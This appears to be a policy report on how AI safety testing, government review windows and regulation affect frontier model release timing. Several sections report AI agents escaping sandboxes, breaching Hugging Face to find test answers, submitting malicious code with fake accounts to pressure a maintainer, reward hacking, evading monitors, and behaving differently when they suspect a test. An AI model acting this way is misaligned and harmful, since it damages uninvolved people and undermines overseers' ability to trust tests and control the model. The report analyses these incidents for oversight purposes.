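Tests can also show developers what to fix in a model. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model works in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and testers record whether it uses passwords or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). OpenAI had a similar result when it tested whether models would attack decoy targets instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

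In the break-even formula, a fall from 39% to 3.1% makes d about 0.92, so Anthropic could release more than twelve times as many models without raising the yearly risk from this behaviour. This assumes that the behaviour fell as much in real use as in the test, which is doubtful, partly because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. If the real fall were half as large, d would be 0.46, and 85% more releases would cancel it out, an increase that a company speeding up sharply could reach.

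It is also hard to know how much the test helped. Anthropic changed many things between the two models, and might have improved this behaviour without measuring it so carefully. But a fault like this would be difficult to fix without some way to detect it, so the test probably contributed.

### Anthropic's delays

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, would begin at least six weeks late, in January, so that the company could first improve its security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). The delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted it. The delay comes before most of the model exists, much earlier than release, although Johnson (2026),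 in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to the model's release.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and this delay has a clearer link to testing. The company found that its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. The automated system for attacking safeguards that Anthropic had reported on in October might have revealed this problem, since it finds holes quickly, but Anthropic has not confirmed the connection. If the system did reveal the problem, faster testing led to the delay.

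Johnson reports that Anthropic also delayed one model's full internal deployment while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The 14-day wait before research use applies the same idea to future models, and faster tools could not shorten it.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the effect of the six-week training delay. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at other companies continue in the meantime.

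The exact number depends on the forecasters' model, but one company's delay does seem to slow the field much less than it slows the company. The delay's stated aim is to make the next model safer, and six weeks of security work could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. Amodei also hopes that other companies will follow, and a delay by several leading labs at once would probably postpone those capabilities by more.

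### How METR judged Anthropic's evidence

METR has examined how well one company's evidence supports its decisions. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, gave a best guess that Anthropic was right about the level of risk.

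But METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

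As models improve, limited capability stops being a reason to release them, which is a serious problem for release decisions. With faster versions of existing tests, Anthropic would learn sooner that a model had become more capable, but would still lack evidence about whether it was safe. To get that evidence, somebody has to invent better tests.

The review also came about three months after the date it assessed, too late to affect the models that Anthropic was already selling. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, but it does not require the company to wait for their comments before releasing a model. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since given METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models. That could let outsiders test earlier and more thoroughly than when they had only a few days at the end of development.

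### Where the saved time went

For routine releases, testing at OpenAI seems to have become shorter and more automated, and the company has said that it wanted tests to keep pace with frequent releases. An alarming test result can lead to a delay of several weeks, as with Astra and with Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that testers will use extra time for deeper work if their company lets them. How much time outside testers get depends mostly on the company.

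Better testing tools have probably saved time on ordinary models and added time on the most dangerous ones. This conclusion is tentative because there are few cases and the companies chose which ones to describe. Labs have more reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety than that they cut a test short.

There also seems to be no public record that would settle whether faster tests lead to earlier releases. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, and Anthropic promises to publish the results, but neither company's framework commits it to publishing how long the tests took. Bernardo and colleagues could compare open-source projects before and after automation because those projects keep public, dated records of every change. A similar study of frontier labs would need the dates when each model's testing began and ended, when repairs were finished, and when everything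 else was ready for launch. Without the date when everything else was ready, even a complete list of testing times would not show whether faster tests had brought any release forward.

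## Can tests make models stronger or cause harm themselves?

Tests can affect a race even when they don't change any release date. If a computer can score a test, a developer can train a model on it, so a test built to detect a dangerous ability can also help produce that ability. Tests can also do damage directly. In several cyber tests in 2026, models acted against people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

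### How a test becomes a training environment

Frontier labs now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Barber and Denain describe the process in an article for the research group Epoch AI. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a grader, usually another program, scores the attempt. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring strategies more likely. An automatically scored test already supplies the task and the score, so the developer only has to add the weight update and repeat the process many times.

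Some common training methods score several attempts at the same task and compare each score with the average. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts, of which two succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, so the average is about 0.03. Each success is 0.97 above average and each failure is 0.03 below, so the update makes the successes much more likely and the failures slightly less likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model could solve at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time.

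Testers face a similar limit, because they can't tell which model is better from a suite that all models fail or all pass. So the tests most useful for measurement are often the most useful for training too.

Coding tests convert easily, since a program can check whether the repaired code works. Many cyber tests do too. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model either retrieves a hidden piece of data or doesn't. Agent tasks convert well once somebody has built a copy of the software. Barber and Denain's examples include an imitation of Airbnb in which the model looks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on certain dates.

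Tests that need expert judgement are much harder to turn into training material. If an expert takes an hour to judge an attempt, 64 attempts at one task take 64 hours. A laboratory study of whether a model helps people to grow a pathogen would be slower still. A second model can do the grading from a written list of criteria, but the model being trained may then learn to earn high grades instead of doing the work well. Held-out tests, whose tasks the developer has never seen, can't become training material unless they leak.

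### The market for training environments

Labs can pay for training environments instead of waiting for someone to publish a test. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year, according to a 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. In July 2026 the data company Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds such environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026), published the same month, describes a start-up whose environments both train and test agents and whose backers included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

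Reinforcement learning environments are used mainly for training. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. The analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains in ability to labs putting more computing power into reinforcement learning.

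Rival countries can also buy from the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Some of that money goes to training environments, but there is no separate figure for them.

These prices suggest that publishing a test saves a frontier lab very little money. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. ExploitGym, a suite that measures whether models can exploit software flaws, has 898 tasks, so a lab could commission that many for roughly $180,000 to $1.8 million. Even at $20,000 each, which only the most complex tasks occasionally reach, they would cost about $18 million. By comparison, OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

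A published suite could still be worth more than it would cost to commission. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it very hard to produce many tasks without losing quality, and one thought the makers of widely used benchmarks were probably the best people to build them. A free and carefully checked suite would therefore help smaller developers most. People do turn some benchmarks into training environments, and Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for these environments, has offered bounties for ones based on prominent benchmarks.

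### ARC-AGI-3 and the eight months to a perfect score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the games, while frontier models at the time scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

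| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | no score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results for both. With no further training, the same model scored 37 percentage points higher in the adapted setup, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

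ARC Prize set a target in March and OpenAI hit it eight months later, which suggests but doesn't prove that the benchmark caused the progress. OpenAI clearly cared about the score, since its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% alongside other perfect or nearly perfect results. (The Next Web ran a sceptical headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.) ARC Prize also wants its benchmarks to influence research, and writes of a "feedback loop" between new research questions and advances in AI.

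But the timing is weak evidence. A large part of the rise came from the setup, and models were improving quickly at many other things. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, while it was still doing badly at these games. Other companies' models improved too. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra.

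The way people choose benchmarks also makes fast progress on them likely. ARC Prize looked for tasks that people could do but models could not yet, so a general improvement in models would raise scores steeply even if nobody had trained on the games.

ARC Prize also bases its official scores on unpublished games, so a model can't succeed by memorising the public ones. ARC Prize reports that a prize-winning entrant in its public contest found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

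A lab could still have built thousands of similar games and trained on them. To find out, outsiders would need the lab's training records or a second, unannounced set of games in the same style. The benchmark probably steered some work, such as OpenAI's search for better settings, but most of the rise would probably have happened without it.

### Measuring an ability without teaching it

The obvious reply to worries about capability tests is that nobody can set a limit on an ability without measuring it. The labs' safety frameworks all depend on capability thresholds, and a government that wanted to block dangerous models would need some way to identify them. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI says it runs cyber tests with some safeguards switched off to learn the most a model can do, so that it can design safeguards to match. The argument is strong because labs will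 train models to write code anyway, and a model that is good at writing code will probably become good at breaking it. Without the tests, that ability would develop unnoticed.

Good measurement can make a model more useful. At its "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 98% in the adapted one. If a regulator had set a limit of 50%, the model would have been under it in the standard setup and over it in the adapted one. So testers of dangerous abilities need to look for the setup that gets the most out of a model. When they find it, the developer also learns how to get better work out of the model.

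Keeping test tasks private can limit their use for training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that for its earlier benchmarks, ARC Prize reported the best scores only on private and "semi-private" tasks, to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. This protection is only partial, because testing a closed model normally means sending the tasks to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep a copy.

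Test makers can also publish their methods and results but hold back the tasks and answers, though fewer people can then look for mistakes. ExploitGym's makers, who described the suite in a May 2026 paper, warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI then checked its own results and found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. If the tasks are secret, a developer might see only a low score and conclude that its model is safer than it is.

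A government can keep the tests itself, as the United States plans to do with its classified cyber benchmark. If it also ran the models on its own computers, the developer would never see the tasks. But the developer would get less help fixing any problems the test revealed, and the public would have to trust the result.

Keeping a test secret probably does little to slow the growth of models' abilities, because labs can buy or build so much other training material. The main benefit of secrecy is that the test's results stay meaningful.

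### Scores near the ceiling

A score of 100% shows that a model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do. GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Its successor can score at most two points higher, however much better it is.

High scores can also come from training on the test. Developers may do this deliberately, or the questions may have spread to web pages they use as training data, a problem called contamination. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. Cisco built an internal benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure them.

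Models can still score higher on ExploitGym. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%, according to figures collected by the software developer Simon Willison. But if the 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, the highest achievable score is 78%, and Astra has already reached more than half of that. A policy that set the danger level at 80% would then never take effect.

### Models that suspect a test

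A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that its newer models could often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

AISI has found the same in its own tests. For an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave each of four models the role of research assistant in a simulated frontier lab. They watched for attempts to sabotage safety research and checked whether the model could tell such a scenario from real use. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

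A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seemed to affect a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

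In the worst case, the effect could be very large. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 40% of tests as tests, testers will see it misbehave in 6% of them. If a later version classifies 96% as tests, they will see misbehaviour in 0.4%. The new version would look 15 times safer, although its behaviour in real use had not improved. There is no evidence that any current model's behaviour differs this much, but a falling rate of misbehaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety when the model is classifying more of them as tests.

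Testers can partly get around this by watching models during real use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the December research by Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), also examined how well that works. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 described the experiments in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one, AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will therefore miss more of its thinking.

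In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the runs in which it refused to try, which were 64% of its total. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring therefore remains useful, but both it and the tests are becoming less reliable.

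### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on the two models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers.

*Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes Hugging Face's side of the intrusion. The company's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but it found no sign of tampering with the models and data it hosts for the public. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible.

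OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in its training runs got onto the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing an internal system, but they decided they did not need to stop it. After that system failed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

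On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, prompted by a new alert the day before, OpenAI connected the two events and stopped the ExploitGym tests. It told the public the next day. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model, which it had never intended to release.

The tasks that no model had solved seem to have played a big part. They made up 22% of the suite but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve, and they became more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work.

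Training had also taught models to cheat. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that models had been rewarded for getting answers in ways it had not intended. In one case, a model was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original, but it found the original, copied it and received full marks. Such behaviour increased over the training runs that led to the research model. This may be the worst consequence of turning flawed tests into training environments, because the model gets better at finding the flaws as well as at doing the task.

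In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) announced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". It has since cut high-risk tests off from the internet with several independent barriers and extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. Staff who receive a serious alert are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement with hindsight, but the agents' activity had been conspicuous enough to set off older alarms in June.

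Besides contributing to the delay of Astra, the breach made later tests slower and more expensive to run.

### Other incidents in cyber tests

AISI had its own incident the same month. It had deliberately given models internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise, to match a real attacker's tools. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents combined, as Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

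In this case, the model behaved worse because it suspected a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. So a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual in one kind of test and much worse in another.

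Anthropic found four more incidents in cyber tests built by one outside partner. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet, and Claude got into other organisations' systems. One incident happened in January 2026 but was not found until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

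There may be other, unconfirmed cases. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) used public data to trace OpenAI agents that had probed websites, including Australian government sites, between March and September. The researchers thought the agents might have been taking part in an evaluation, but could not be sure.

AISI, Britain's main testing body, responded to its incident by pausing its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. It was still not running them when OpenAI released Astra in early September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing around 1 October: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs tests.

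## Do government tests before release slow AI companies down?

OpenAI didn't have to wait for Britain's AISI to resume its tests before releasing Astra, because AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a release. The main American scheme is also voluntary, at least officially, and there is no public evidence that its tests have delayed a release. But US officials restricted access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, before the scheme was ready.

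### How the American scheme works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave security agencies 60 days to build the classified cyber benchmark and choose a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model, which would give it some warning.

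The government has up to 30 days of access to a qualifying model before "other trusted partners" receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of these partners. The government helps choose the partners, who are supposed to use their early access to strengthen their defences. The order sets no interval between their access and the public's, and it doesn't cover the developer's own use of the model.

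Because the order rules out licensing, a developer can skip the review entirely or release the model after a bad result. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if the review is too short or the criteria are too narrow. The criteria are already narrow in that they cover only cyber ability, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order is also meant to speed up some uses of AI. Under it, the best and most secure technology is to be "deployed rapidly" against threats, and agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Three days later, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that has tested a model for 30 days can presumably start using it sooner,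 so the testing period could both delay public release and speed up government use.

### From 90 days to 30

The May draft had a window of up to 90 days, and Trump declined to sign it for fear of losing ground to China. Companies reportedly wanted 14 days, and the version he signed had 30. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, quotes a CNBC reporter who called the signed order "scaled back" and slightly weaker than expected. It was still a big change for Trump, who on his first day back in office had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing.

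How much a window delays a release depends on how long the developer's other pre-release work takes. While the government examines the model, the developer can run its own tests, build safeguards and prepare the launch. The table gives the delay for two imaginary developers, one that needs six weeks for this work and one that needs 20 days. It assumes that government access starts when the other work does, and that the government uses the whole window.

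| Length of window | Delay if other work takes 42 days | Delay if other work takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | none | none |
| 30 days | none | 10 days |
| 90 days | 48 days | 70 days |

On these figures, the cut from 90 days to 30 removed all of the delay for the slower developer and most of it for the faster one. Trump's worry was therefore reasonable for the draft but much less so for the final order. The real delay could be longer than in the table, because the window comes before release to trusted partners, who might otherwise have received the model within days.

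### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The next day, more than ten companies sent representatives to the White House to review it. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that they were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been quite final. On 10 September CBS News found that the White House had still not published it.

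Officials told the companies that, for now, the tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption is strange because developers can't recall these models once they are released. It also means that a developer close behind the leaders could avoid the wait by publishing its model's weights, which would be the worse outcome if the model were dangerous.

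Keeping the benchmark secret makes it hard for developers to train on it. But a developer can't tell how close its model is to the threshold without asking, and outsiders can't tell whether the testers take three days or the full 30.

### American tests before British ones

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model".

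AISI usually tests models before release, but this time the companies launched without its tests. It isn't clear whether the US agencies had finished their own tests by then. The request therefore seems to have kept the British testers from testing before release, without delaying the companies. One would expect this when two governments test one after the other and the company sets the launch date. If each government could insist on 30 days of testing, the launch would be delayed by 60 days, or by 30 if they tested at the same time.

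AISI probably lost less than it might have, since its riskiest cyber tests were still on hold. It was also able to test Mythos 5.2 before release.

### Has any release moved?

In mid-June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, 高 reports. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials had to approve some of them one by one.

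These cases are not evidence that tests under the order slow releases, because the framework did not exist yet and Anthropic's models were already out. Officials may have relied on tests of what the models could do, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. In early August, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria for evaluating models and its basis for the restriction on Anthropic.

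The cases make it doubtful that the scheme is really voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a soft form of compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Hess (2026) had raised the same doubt in July in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. If Ji is right, companies may accept the tests partly to avoid something worse. A clean result might even save time by making a sudden export order less likely.

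No release is publicly known to have been delayed by the 30-day window. Astra is the obvious candidate because it came out a month after the framework was finished, but OpenAI attributed the delay to its own tests and the Hugging Face breach. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the window doesn't delay releases, because the framework is secret and companies rarely publish their original release dates.

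### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes one by one:

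1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from getting into outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

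The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It doesn't require a company to finish an audit before a release, or to hold a model back if the audit goes badly. Trump called it "morally binding". He argued that the companies would police one another because their own businesses were at stake, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that he also planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The same day, he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

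The Accord probably has little direct effect on release dates, especially since the companies were already doing some of what it calls for. But the second and fourth layers address a real weakness. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster model testing months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the tests went ahead without proper security checks. An independent board committee might have asked about those checks if someone had kept it informed.

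Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the risks. The signatories acknowledge in the Accord that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start.

### Laws that can bind

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

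Even so, the EU's AI Act doesn't make a company wait for approval before it releases a general-purpose model. The closest thing to a wait is the 20 business days that the code of practice sets for most evaluations, which is about as long as the American window. The Commission's first big case may not concern a release. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

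California's Senate Bill 53 has no approval step or waiting period, and a company can write the required transparency report while it prepares the launch. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A lab with revenue of $1 billion a month earns that in under an hour, so bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

Amodei's outline for federal legislation, published in November, goes further than either law. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole, including government power to block risky training. The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before researchers can use each new model. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep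 working with older models in the meantime.

| Scheme | Outside tests | Power to block a release | Built-in wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | voluntary, cyber only | none | up to 30 days before release to partners |
| White House Accord | audit of controls, at no set time | none | none |
| EU AI Act | Commission can evaluate models | can restrict market access | none |
| California SB 53 | not required | none | none |
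| Amodei's proposals | required for the most powerful models | yes | 60–90 days before use in AI research |

### Do such rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that big companies ask for rules to keep smaller ones out. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had made a similar argument about open-weight models, warning that early restrictions would leave the market to a few large companies with closed models. All three have a commercial interest in open models, though that doesn't make them wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is currently winning it set the pace.

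A waiting period shrinks the leading lab's lead if its rivals don't have to wait as long. Suppose the leader is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival. If both have to wait 30 days, the lead is still 60 days. If only the leader's model is capable enough to be covered, the lead shrinks to 30 days. The American window, with its capability threshold and its exemption for open-weight models, should therefore help challengers more than leaders. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would also fall hardest on whichever company had the strongest model for internal research, which could well be Anthropic.

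A leading company could still have a selfish reason to want the wait made compulsory. Its rivals would catch up if it paused alone, but a law that binds everyone would let it slow down and keep its lead.

The charge is stronger where officials have discretion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the American order has no public criteria for becoming a "trusted partner". A large company with good contacts in Washington may get early access more easily than an equally competent small one. An approval rule with a long queue would also be hardest on a start-up, which may have only one product and a few months of money left.

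### Fixed windows and open-ended gates

Under a fixed window, testers get a set number of days, after which the developer can release the model even if testing is unfinished. Under an open-ended gate, the developer must wait until the testers finish. Better testing tools have very different effects under the two rules.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government has one team that tests one model at a time, each test takes 30 days on average, and developers submit nine models a year. Under an open-ended gate, the team is busy 74% of the time. The queueing formula for a single test site gives an average wait of about 85 days before testing starts, so the gate takes about 115 days including the test.

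If a new tool halves the length of the test, the wait falls to about 9 days and the total to 24. If the government hires a second team instead, the wait falls to about 5 days and the total to 35. Either fairly modest investment brings releases forward by around three months, mostly by shortening the wait.

If the testing window is fixed at 30 days, neither a faster tool nor a second team changes a release date. But if the nine models arrive at random, about three-quarters of them will share part of their window with another model, and a single team will have to divide its time. At Google's autumn pace of one model every 12 days, two or three of its models alone would be in testing at once. Either investment then allows more tests of each model in the same 30 days, and can leave the developer more of that time to fix problems.

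A shortage of testers therefore delays releases under a gate, but under a window it makes the tests shallower. Companies stuck in a queue have a strong reason to lobby for more testers, while a company whose window expires loses nothing if the government barely looked at its model. The American scheme is vulnerable to shallow testing because the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the testing would have.

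The American window can be shorter than 30 days, because the order allows "up to" 30. If the NSA finishes in a week and tells the developer so, the model can go to partners three weeks earlier, so faster tests do speed up the release. A government that wanted all the saved time to go into safety would have to set a minimum length too. It could also let testers extend the window when they find something alarming, which would turn it into a gate for the few models that most need one.

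Adding testing capacity can also add steps. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, and proposes that federally funded research centres check its work. It accepts that this would take more time and money but thinks it is manageable, because the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. If testing had no time limit, the extra check would lengthen the wait unless the centres took over some of the testing. Under the 30-day limit it would add no delay, but the NSA and the centres would have to share the 30 days.

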